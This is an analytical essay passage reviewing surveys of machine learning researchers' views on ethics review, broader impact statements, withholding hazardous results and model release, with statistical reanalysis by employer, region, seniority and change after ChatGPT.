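Machine learning researchers faced something like a review in 2020, when NeurIPS required impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the official guidance was limited and included advice for researchers who foresaw no effects on society from their theoretical work.

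*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of researchers about the requirement. Abuhamad and Rheault, who both worked at the Montreal company Element AI, circulated an anonymous questionnaire through email lists, Slack channels and social media. Of the 50 people who answered, 74 percent had submitted a paper to the conference.

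Most of those who had written a statement spent less than two hours on it, and 84 percent worked on it only with their co-authors. This is close to the hour-long discussion among authors that respondents had assessed in 2019. The important difference is that the new requirement made authors write something but did not require them to consider changing what they published.

Many did not take the statement seriously. More than 75 percent of the submitters believed that the conference ignored the statements when choosing papers, and almost 90 percent thought it unclear how reviewers would assess them. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement one more burden on overworked researchers. Others valued writing it because it made them think about the effects of their work.

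Of the 50 respondents, 56 percent disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement. A respondent could support the requirement but find this framing too broad and prefer a narrower question about misuse. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and these respondents were volunteers, so people with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. The survey is better evidence of the kinds of reaction authors had than of how common each one was.

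The irritation is consistent with the 2019 result, because a researcher can want colleagues to discuss dangerous work and still resent writing a page about the social effects of a theorem. But the irritation suggests that general approval of review is a poor guide to how much effort researchers will put into a particular form of it. Similarly, among the language researchers surveyed by Kaffee and colleagues, about three in ten took no steps against misuse, although most considered it important.

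NeurIPS rejected only four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The statements provide little evidence about withholding. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyses all 1,898 final statements, but unsubmitted papers have no statements, and authors who withheld a result from a submitted paper had no reason to mention it there.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Researchers were much more positive about a scheme at Stanford University that Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues designed and evaluated (*ESR*, 2021). Applicants for grants from a large AI programme had to describe the risks of their project to society and how they would reduce them. At least two academics on a panel then commented on each proposal the programme wanted to fund. The programme released the money only when the process was complete.

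In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals and asked the researchers behind 16 of them to respond to its comments. It eventually supported all 41. It could recommend against funding a project but treated that as a last resort, and the programme made the final decision.

The team then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 smaller projects and received responses from 23 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their research. But 37 percent of those whom the panel had not asked to respond further would take part again only if they had to. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could point to specific changes, and one team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy.

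This is good evidence that some researchers welcome review after experiencing it, which a question about a hypothetical procedure could not show. It is weaker evidence about researchers in general, because every respondent had been through a process that ended in the panel's support, and a few had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review. Respondents also saw a practical benefit, with 73 percent agreeing that the process made public criticism of their project less likely.

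The Stanford review took place before funding, so the panel advised on research that teams had not yet done. Researchers raised dual use in 10 of the 35 statements for the smaller projects, and panel members raised it in their comments on 8. But the remedies that Bernstein and colleagues describe are changes of design and emphasis. One team planned a device to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer or government could use for surveillance. After discussions with the panel, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper from the project, which meant publishing more than they had planned.

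The contrast with NeurIPS suggests that researchers judge a review partly by what they get from it. The Stanford panel offered comments early enough to use, while NeurIPS authors wrote their statements at the end of a project and mostly believed that nobody would consider them. The most common criticism in the Stanford interviews was too little guidance, and 92 percent of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents wanted examples of good statements. Neither group had to accept a decision to withhold work they wanted to publish, so their reactions don't show whether they would have accepted one.

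### Why commercial secrecy is not evidence of support

Much machine learning research stays unpublished, but this doesn't show that the field accepts withholding hazardous results, because the reasons may have nothing to do with possible harm. A company may keep a model's weights private so that it can charge for access, and academics may never find time to tidy up their code.

The motives are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. A company concerned only with profit would keep a harmless technique for cheaper training secret because it would be valuable to competitors, while a researcher concerned only with misuse would publish it. They would do the reverse with a dangerous result that has no commercial value. A powerful new model is often both valuable and dangerous, so keeping it private fits either motive and is weak evidence for both.

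The two kinds of secrecy also exclude different people. A company protecting its business wants to keep its methods from rivals but will sell access to almost anyone else, including customers who may misuse the product. Someone worried about misuse would want to limit those customers' access, but might not mind if a careful rival saw the details.

A company's publication practices are only indirect evidence of its researchers' attitudes, because managers usually decide what the company publishes. Employees who sign confidentiality agreements accept them as a condition of the job and may dislike them. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, for example, worried about the secrecy they expected from companies.

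The life scientists' survey provides a small test of whether working under commercial secrecy makes people favour restrictions on publication. Respondents in industry rated such restrictions 2.7 out of 5 on average, and academics rated them 2.4. Both averages are below the neutral midpoint of 3, so even scientists in industry leaned against restricting publication over possible misuse.

The question about changes in behaviour was also better designed than a count of unpublished work, because it asked only about changes that respondents had made for fear of bioterrorism. A survey of machine learning researchers would need to ask for reasons too. Otherwise, someone who has never released a model because their employer sells access to it would be counted as a supporter of withholding.

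## Differences by employer, seniority and region

The clearest difference between groups in these surveys is over whether authors should share trained models. In 2019, respondents with a first degree from Asia were much more insistent on sharing than those with one from North America. Academics were perhaps a little more insistent than company researchers. None of the papers reports how views on review or release vary with seniority, and senior researchers were less likely than others to answer the 2019 survey.

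### Universities and companies in 2019

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between respondents in academia and industry in how openly they think authors should share their work. Their supplement gives each group's average rating for each part of a project, on the scale from 0 (it doesn't matter) to 5 (authors must share it every time), with a standard error. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average, and a 95 percent margin of error is about two standard errors.

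| Part of the project | Academia | Industry | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 4.80 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Results | 4.63 | 4.65 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.47 | 4.53 | −0.06 | −0.4 |
| Algorithms | 4.35 | 4.06 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| Code | 3.77 | 3.61 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Training data | 3.60 | 3.28 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Trained model | 3.54 | 3.05 | 0.49 | 2.1 |

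The largest gap is for trained models, where the standard errors are 0.12 for academia and 0.20 for industry:

$$\frac{3.54 - 3.05}{\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.20^2}} = \frac{0.49}{0.23} \approx 2.1$$

If the two groups really had the same views on trained models, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 4 percent of the time. That would be suggestive if the survey had asked only about models. But it asked about seven parts, and the chance that at least one of seven would show such a gap is roughly

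$$1 - (1 - 0.036)^7 \approx 0.23$$

or almost one in four. After a standard correction for seven comparisons, a gap has to reach about 2.7 standard errors to count as significant, and this one doesn't.

The pattern across the table is somewhat better evidence than any single row. Company researchers were as insistent as academics about methods and results, but less insistent about everything else. For the three parts that researchers release separately from the paper (code, data and models), the gap averages 0.32 points, which is between 2.3 and 2.9 standard errors, depending on how similarly each person answered the items. Choosing those three rows after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but a small real difference seems more likely than not.

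Even if the difference is real, both groups favour sharing. The industry average for trained models is almost exactly 3, the answer that researchers should be encouraged to share. Industry researchers also work for employers that profit from keeping code, data and models private, so their lower ratings may have nothing to do with concern about misuse.

The counts in the supplement imply that 277 of the 373 respondents worked in academia and 108 in industry, so at least 12 worked in both. Because these respondents count toward both averages, the gap between people who work only at a university and people who work only at a company may be slightly larger than the table shows.

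Neither the article nor its supplement breaks down responses on pre-publication review by employer, so the only evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that academics and company researchers differed by about 0.01 points on a five-point scale in how much priority they gave to AI safety research, after controlling for gender and region. Support for review rises only weakly with that priority, so this result gives no reason to expect a gap on review but doesn't rule one out.

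Answers to the survey's questions on military research suggest that company researchers are not generally less supportive of restraint than academics. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the two groups were almost equally opposed to other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, at −1.31 for academia and −1.29 for industry. Company researchers were more opposed to work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (−0.54, against −0.19 for academics). That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is as easy to overinterpret as the gap for trained models.

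### Where researchers took their first degree

The regional gap on trained models is much harder to attribute to chance. The supplement groups people by where they took their first degree:

| Region of first degree | Code | Training data | Trained model | People who rated trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 3.92 | 3.61 | 4.04 | 45 |
| Europe | 3.94 | 3.67 | 3.29 | 41 |
| North America | 3.40 | 3.45 | 3.16 | 34 |

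For trained models, Asia and North America differ by 0.88 points, or about 3.8 standard errors of the difference (the regional standard errors are 0.15 and 0.18). Comparing three regions on seven parts of a project gives 21 comparisons, and a strict correction for that many requires a gap of about 3.0 standard errors. This gap is well above that threshold, while the one between Asia and Europe, at 3.0 standard errors, is borderline.

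Most of the regional gap comes from the 27 people in the Asian group whose first degrees were not from China. They must have averaged about 4.3, but the supplement does not say which countries they came from. The 18 people with first degrees from China averaged 3.67 and the 30 with first degrees from the United States averaged 3.25. That difference is only 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a contrast between the two countries.

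Where respondents took their first degree is also a poor guide to where they work now. Among respondents to the whole survey, 39 percent had a first degree from Asia but 12 percent worked there, so at least about two thirds of the Asian-educated respondents worked elsewhere. Their answers may reflect where they trained, the jobs they moved into or who chooses to emigrate, so the answers are poor evidence about laboratories in Asia. The supplement does not break down the sharing questions by place of work.

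Career stage is a more plausible explanation for the regional difference than habits in using rating scales. If respondents from Asia simply tended to choose higher answers, they should have rated training data higher too, but there the gap with North America is only 0.16 points. If more of the Asian-educated respondents were students, for example, they may have depended more on models that other people had trained and released. This remains a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not publish an analysis of the sharing answers that holds career stage or employer constant.

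The gap also does not show that Asian-educated researchers oppose withholding hazardous models. Their average answer is almost exactly 4, which allows for exceptions, and the two groups might have answered more similarly if the question had mentioned danger.

Regional differences also depend on the kind of restraint. Respondents with first degrees from Europe strongly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons (−1.46), and those with first degrees from China opposed it less strongly (−0.89). On surveillance tools, the Chinese-educated group was slightly in favour (0.21) and the European-educated group was against (−0.52). These gaps are 2.7 and 3.0 standard errors, but on trained models the two groups were only about one standard error apart. A region's average on one question therefore does not reliably predict how cautious its researchers are about another.

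The NLP Community Metasurvey cannot settle whether researchers in Asia hold different views, because few of them answered it. Michael and colleagues report that 8 percent of their respondents, about 26 people, lived in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with 26 percent of ACL members. The team noticed the shortage while the survey was running and advertised on WeChat, a Chinese social network, but got few extra replies.

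The 2025 interviews contain a few remarks on regional attitudes, which Field and colleagues call speculative. A professor from China told them that people there did not think an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly designing ever better AI systems) was possible any time soon, and that Chinese AI companies were mainly interested in applications. Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom. People who doubt that a danger is near have less reason to withhold results because of it, but nobody asked these participants about withholding.

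### Who did not answer the 2019 survey

Respondents were more junior than the nonrespondents Zhang and colleagues sampled, with an average h-index of 14.4 against 19.7. A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each, so the index tends to rise over a career. The typical respondent also had about 40 percent fewer total citations.

Scaling the sample of nonrespondents up to everyone who did not reply gives a rough response rate for each group. The groups overlap because doctoral students count as academics and some people have jobs in both sectors.

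| Group | Share of respondents | Share of nonrespondents | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 33% | 20% | 26% |
| Everyone except doctoral students | 67% | 80% | 15% |
| People with a post or place at a university | 80% | 68% | 20% |
| People without one | 20% | 32% | 12% |
| People who work in industry | 35% | 36% | 17% |

Researchers who work at a company and have no university post are the people most likely to be missing from the responses, even though people in industry overall replied at the same rate as the whole sample. The shares for universities and industry add up to 115 percent among respondents, so at least 15 percent of respondents worked in both. Among nonrespondents the shares add up to 104 percent, which requires an overlap of only 4 percent. Researchers who work only in industry may also be the ones whose employers restrict publication most.

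The small number of company researchers also limits the comparison. Between 42 and 51 of them rated each part of a project, compared with 103 to 135 academics. For trained models, the industry average has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so even a fairly large difference from academia would be hard to confirm.

When Zhang and colleagues considered all the characteristics together, only a lower h-index and work in academia still predicted a reply. Being a doctoral student did not, presumably because most students have a low h-index.

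How much this distorts the overall results depends on whether junior and senior researchers disagree, which the survey's published tables do not show. The effect on the majority in favour of review is probably small, as with the surplus of academics. Even if doctoral students were 20 points more favourable than everyone else, correcting their share would lower overall support by only about 2 points. The bigger problem is that the survey provides so little information about senior researchers, who often decide what a group publishes and who had to take part in review under the survey's definition.

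Giving more weight to the senior people who replied would not necessarily help. Michael and colleagues considered weighting underrepresented groups more heavily in their own survey but decided against it, for reasons that also apply here. When a group has few respondents, extra weight mostly amplifies noise, and those few may differ from the many who did not answer.

### Seniority and sector among language researchers

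The metasurvey has the opposite imbalance, toward senior researchers. Forty-one percent of respondents were faculty or senior managers, and 39 percent had more than 20 publications in the field. Only 35 percent were students, compared with 53 percent of ACL members, though many student members would not have published enough to qualify for the survey. The team emailed hundreds of prolific authors personally, which probably explains some of the difference.

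The paper on the NLP Community Metasurvey, by Michael and colleagues, gives no breakdown by career stage or sector for the statement that it is unethical to build and release easily misused systems, and leaves further comparisons to an online tool. It does list the ten strongest correlations between respondents' backgrounds and their opinions. The weakest of these is 0.19, and the statement about misuse is not on the list. Its correlation with sector or career stage should therefore be no higher than 0.19, which loosely limits how large those differences could be.

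A correlation can be converted into an approximate gap in agreement. If a share $g$ of respondents belongs to a group and a share $a$ of all respondents agrees, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to a gap of about

$$r\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{g(1-g)}}$$

With 59 percent agreement and 22 percent of respondents in industry, a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of about 23 points. For faculty and senior managers, the gap is 19 points. Absence from the list therefore rules out only very large differences. Company researchers could be 15 points more or less likely than academics to agree with the statement without the difference appearing there.

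The strongest correlation on the list is between working in academia and thinking that private firms have too much influence on the field. Eighty-two percent of academics thought so, compared with 58 percent of respondents in industry. This could affect views on release, because researchers who resent that influence may dislike seeing companies keep their models to themselves, though they could still think it wrong to release a dangerous system.

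There is one faint sign of a difference by experience. Michael and colleagues looked for clusters of opinions that tend to go together. In one cluster, having more than 20 publications was associated with rejecting the claim that systems for predicting people's psychological characteristics are inherently unethical. The cluster accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in the data. It also includes disillusionment with the quality of the field's research, so it may have little to do with restraint.

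### Company experts in 2023 and 2025

Among the hand-picked experts surveyed in 2023, those from AI companies favoured precautions most. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports average agreement with its 50 proposed practices on a scale from −2 to 2: 1.54 for respondents at AI companies, 1.36 for those in civil society and 1.16 for academics. The company average was significantly higher than each of the others.

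That result is less certain than it looks. The reported test statistics are in the hundreds of thousands or more, which is possible only if the team compared individual ratings rather than people. Each respondent gave up to 50 ratings, and someone who agrees with one precaution is likely to agree with the next, so the ratings are not independent. With 25 respondents from companies and 13 from academia, a few unusually agreeable or critical people could produce much of the gap.

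The team also drew some of its 50 statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, so company staff were partly endorsing their employers' practices, while academics had no such reason to approve. When the team tested each statement separately, it found no significant difference between sectors on any of them, including those on reviewing research before publication and open-sourcing powerful models. But with only 13 academics, the survey could detect only a very large difference, so this result is only weak evidence that company experts and academics agree about release.

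The 2025 interviews found a clearer division, though over the risk rather than over withholding results. All participants from leading AI companies took seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, and said their colleagues regularly discussed it. Most also saw a fairly clear path to it. Academics were more divided about the path, and most of the participants who expressed little concern about the risks were academics.

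Field and colleagues offer several explanations. Company researchers said they had watched progress up close and seen earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture where people reward criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised such scenarios at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a motive to exaggerate what their systems will do because they want to impress investors.

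Researchers who expect dangerous systems soon have more reason to favour withholding them, so this division could lead to different attitudes to release. The interviews cannot show whether it does, because when discussing release, participants only predicted what companies would do.

Even a well-measured gap between employers would leave its cause uncertain. Participants at the companies said that strong believers in rapid progress often leave academia to work there. Company staff may therefore differ from academics because of who applies, because of what people see after joining, or both. To separate these effects, a survey team would have to question the same researchers before and after they change employers.

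## Whether attitudes changed after 2022

Public awareness of AI and its possible dangers grew quickly in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers' views on publishing hazardous results may have changed too, but nobody appears to have measured this. Measuring a change would require asking comparable researchers the same question before and after the release, and no known survey has done this for withholding. The best substitute is a question about whether society should give AI safety research more priority. The share of researchers who favored more priority rose a lot between 2016 and 2022, but hardly at all in the year after ChatGPT's release.

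The questions that come closer to withholding were each asked only once. Zhang and colleagues asked theirs in 2019, and Michael and colleagues finished their survey of natural language processing researchers about five months before ChatGPT appeared. Schuett and colleagues surveyed a hand-picked panel of experts about five months after ChatGPT appeared, but that panel is not comparable with the earlier samples.

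### The priority of AI safety research

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, explains in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that her team writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading publication venues and keeps almost all the questions identical between rounds. Most questions go to a random subset of respondents.

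One repeated question is how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the share who answered "more" or "much more" in the first three rounds. The table adds the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used a different definition.

| Fieldwork | People who answered | Want more priority | Definition of safety research |
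|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | Work aimed mainly at reducing risks |
| September–October 2019 | 284 | 68% | Work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what operators intend |
| June–August 2022 | 263 | 68% | Same as 2016 |
| October 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | Same as 2016 |

The 2022 and 2023 rounds are on either side of ChatGPT's release. The difference between them is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of

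$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{263} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{1329}} \approx 0.062$$

or about 6 points. Sampling error alone therefore leaves room for anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8. ChatGPT may have had a modest effect on this view, but a large one is unlikely.

The rise from 2016 to 2022 is much larger, at 19 points with a margin of error of about 9. It happened before ChatGPT, and the wording did not change. Its timing within those six years is less clear. Taken at face value, the 2019 figure puts the whole rise before that autumn, but the 2019 survey's broader definition could have moved the answers in either direction. Some people may have found robust and trustworthy systems easier to support than research on risk, while others may have thought this kind of engineering already got enough attention.

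Another result shows the risk of including the 2019 survey in this series. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent to the Expert Survey put the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. In the 2019 survey, the median was 2 percent. This dip more likely reflects differences between the surveys than a drop in concern that had fully reversed by 2022, since AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the 2019 question as similar but not identical.

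The priority question also has a moving baseline, because respondents compare what they want with what society currently does. If safety research received more attention in 2023 than in 2022, someone who answered "more" both times wanted a higher level the second time. The headline figure could therefore stay flat even if respondents came to want more safety research. It could also stay flat if some respondents moved from "more" to "much more", since it combines the two answers.

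### Forecasts changed more than concern

Other repeated questions suggest that researchers changed their expectations about AI between 2022 and 2023 much more than their level of concern.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research should have more priority | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 14% | 9% |
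| Put that chance at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
| Think people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research | 59% | 55% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 |

The forecast in the last row moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. If expecting powerful AI sooner were enough to make researchers more cautious, the other rows should show more caution, and they mostly don't. The share who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell by 10 percentage points. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, that fall is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

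The fall is hard to interpret. Average estimates of extremely good outcomes also declined slightly, so respondents may have become less inclined to expect extreme outcomes of either kind. Since support for safety research did not decline at the same time, the fall is not a sign that researchers had stopped caring about risk. But it counts against the idea that ChatGPT alarmed the field as a whole.

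### Misuse and the pace of progress

In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a question closer to the subject of hazardous results. They described eleven possible developments over the next thirty years and asked 1,345 people how much concern each deserved. One was that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Seventy-three percent thought this deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The percentage was the same for rulers using AI to control their populations, and higher only for false information (86 percent) and large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79 percent).

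These answers show that worry about misuse was widespread by the end of 2023, but they don't show whether it was new, because the question had no earlier version. The 2019 respondents had also rated cyberattacks and harmful online content as important problems, though on a different scale. Grace and colleagues add that a scenario might seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

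They also asked in 2023 what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. The answers were close to evenly split:

- much slower: 5 percent
- somewhat slower: 30 percent
- the current speed: 27 percent
- somewhat faster: 23 percent
- much faster: 16 percent

In all, 35 percent preferred slower progress and 39 percent faster. More than three times as many wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), contrasts this disagreement with the broad agreement that research on reducing risks should have higher priority.

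Respondents had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. This removed a common objection to slowing down, that a careful company or country would fall behind a careless one. Even so, only 35 percent preferred slower progress. Since 73 percent were seriously concerned about dangerous groups, at least 38 percent had that concern but did not prefer slower progress, give or take a few points for sampling error.

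Wanting slower progress is also different from wanting authors to withhold results. A researcher might want governments to limit the computing power companies use for training, but want every paper and model to stay public. Another might want progress to be as fast as possible and still think nobody should publish the weights of a model that can help design a virus. The two views overlap when a publication would speed up the whole field, because someone who wants a slowdown may want to withhold a more efficient training method even if it would be harmless in itself. However, the question about pace did not mention publication.

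### Surveys since 2023

The 2024 round of the Expert Survey had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This fits the earlier rounds, but the summary gives no figure for the priority of safety research, so it cannot extend the series. (It also calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.)

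The University College London team also asked about speed in its survey of 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent favoured pushing its development. In the Expert Survey nine months earlier, 35 percent wanted slower progress and 39 percent wanted faster, so this looks like a turn towards caution.

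The difference in wording is enough to explain the difference in results. Someone content with the current speed can reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting a slowdown. In the 2023 survey, 62 percent chose the current speed or something slower, and most of them would presumably have rejected "as quickly as possible" too. If so, opposition to maximum speed was no higher in 2024 and may have been lower. Neither comparison is reliable, because the London respondents could also give a neutral answer.

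Tech Brew also reports that people who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, by contrast, people who took very general AI seriously were somewhat more likely to think it unethical to build and release easily misused systems. Expecting very capable AI can apparently go with either enthusiasm for progress or support for restraint, so even if more researchers came to expect it after 2022, we could not infer from that alone which way their views on publication moved.

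Question format can also make two surveys seem to contradict each other. The London team asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers, from people in more than 90 countries, as evidence against the idea that researchers are fixated on long-term threats to humanity. Yet in the Expert Survey a year earlier, most respondents had put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5 percent or more. A person can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about a more immediate problem. Similarly, only 10.6 percent named malicious use as their main worry in 2024, while 73 percent had thought dangerous groups deserved serious concern in 2023. This difference doesn't show that concern fell, because respondents in 2023 could call all eleven scenarios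 concerning, while the London question asked for a single main worry.

Support for restraint may have grown since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a Digital Journal article, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). The article's summary does not describe the sample or give the question's wording. If the sample resembled the authors surveyed in 2023, when 35 percent preferred slower progress, this would be a rise of more than 15 points in three years. But frontier development covers only a few companies' largest projects, and a researcher may want to slow those without slowing AI in general. The respondents could also have been safety specialists, who might well have given the same answer in 2023. The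 new figure is therefore weak evidence of a change, but it is a reason to repeat the 2023 question.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in July 2026, when its website listed 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signatories. A later copy lists 1,386. The increase does not show that opinion shifted, because the new signatories may have already agreed with the letter and only later heard about it.

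The number of signatures doesn't measure what share of employees supported the statement, because the companies did not put it to all their employees and record how many accepted or refused. People who didn't sign could have disagreed, never seen the letter, or agreed but worried about their jobs. There is also no similar letter from 2021 for comparison. The signatures do show that support was not confined to junior staff or to people outside the main research teams. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company.

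The statement is fairly modest. It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and says that society "may need the option to buy time". The signatories ask the US government only to support work on tools for pacing such research, and do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) calls the language careful and slightly vague, which probably helped the statement attract people with different views. Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported the idea but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

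The letter mentions efforts to monitor the release of frontier models, but it proposes no limits on releases and does not discuss what researchers should publish. In November, some staff at the same companies told Axios they had doubts about releasing the strongest internal models. The letter therefore cannot show how many of its signatories shared those doubts.

### Other explanations for a difference between surveys

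Even when two rounds of a survey use the same question, the difference between them may not come from people changing their minds.

In 2023 the Expert Survey expanded from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the expansion probably had little effect on how the results changed from 2022 to 2023. It cannot explain the earlier rise, because the survey used the same venues in 2016 and 2022.

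Newcomers are a bigger problem, because if their views differ they can shift the average even when nobody changes their mind. The field keeps growing, and invitations to the 2022 and 2023 rounds went to people who had published in the previous year. As a result, many respondents in a later round were not active researchers at the time of an earlier one. In 2023 the median respondent had spent only five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest.

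Suppose that a share $w$ of the 2022 respondents had entered the field since 2016, and that everyone else still held the views of 2016. For overall support to reach 68 percent, support among the newcomers would have to be

$$\frac{0.68 - 0.49(1-w)}{w}$$

For newcomers alone to explain the rise, 87 percent of them would have to want more priority for safety research if they made up half of the respondents, or about 78 percent if they made up two thirds. The first figure seems unlikely and the second is just about believable, so newcomers could account for much of the rise, though perhaps not all of it. They could more easily explain the 2-point change from 2022 to 2023. If a quarter of the 2023 respondents were new, support among them would have to be only 8 points higher than among the rest.

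Small differences in wording can change survey answers more than several years of events. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked a random half of respondents how likely machines were to outperform humans by certain years, and asked the other half in how many years the chance would reach certain levels. The first group's answers put even odds 34 years away, and the second group's put them 17 years away. That 17-year gap, between similar people answering in the same month, is larger than the 13-year shift that followed ChatGPT. The Expert Survey can still track change because it uses both versions in every round, but a comparison between two different teams' questions lacks that consistency.

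Finally, the people who choose to respond may differ from one round to the next. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the possibility that the 2023 Expert Survey was biased towards an alarmist perspective. In the FAQ, Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that her team paid respondents, and that 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 10 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was still 5 percent.

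Grace is defending her own survey, but this last check is strong, because people who have hardly thought about a risk are unlikely to answer a questionnaire to warn others about it. However, she reports the check for the estimates of extinction and not for the priority of safety research. With a response rate of 15 percent and 70 percent support among respondents, there would be no overall majority for more safety research if support among nonrespondents were below about 46 percent.

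A constant bias would distort each year's figure without affecting the change between years, but a change in the bias could create a false trend. In 2023, for example, two widely publicised letters about AI risk may have made some worried researchers keener to reply and annoyed others into ignoring the invitation. A shift of this kind seems unlikely to have produced the whole 19-point rise from 2016 to 2022, because the survey's invitation was so vague, but it could easily produce or hide a change of 2 points.

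The London survey is more exposed to nonresponse bias. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4 percent and notes that the survey team does not appear to report any attempt to measure this bias. A difference of a few points between the London survey and any other should therefore carry little weight.

### From safety research to withholding

The rise in support for safety research would be more informative if that view were closely tied to views on publication. In the 2019 survey the link was weak, with only about 0.25 points more support for review for each extra step of priority. Suppose that the increase from 49 to 70 percent between 2016 and 2023 came from 21 percent of researchers each moving up one step. The predicted change in average support for review is then

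$$0.21 \times 0.25 \approx 0.05$$

which is too small for any of these surveys to detect. The same calculation for sharing gives a change of practically zero.

This prediction is based on differences between people at one moment, which do not reveal all the ways events can change a whole field's views. Researchers could have become more willing to withhold model weights because the models became more capable, without changing their minds about how much safety research the world needs. Views on safety research barely changed between 2022 and 2023, but that does not rule out a change in views on withholding weights.

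Even if a survey team repeated the 2019 questions exactly, it would now be hard to tell a change in attitudes from a change in the technology. When Zhang and colleagues asked how openly authors should share a trained model, the best-known model that anyone had withheld was GPT-2. By July 2026, Fortune reports, Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials examined what it could do. A respondent thinking of those models might answer more cautiously than in 2019 without having changed their principles about when to withhold a result. A survey team could separate the two effects by asking about both a model like GPT-2 and a current one.
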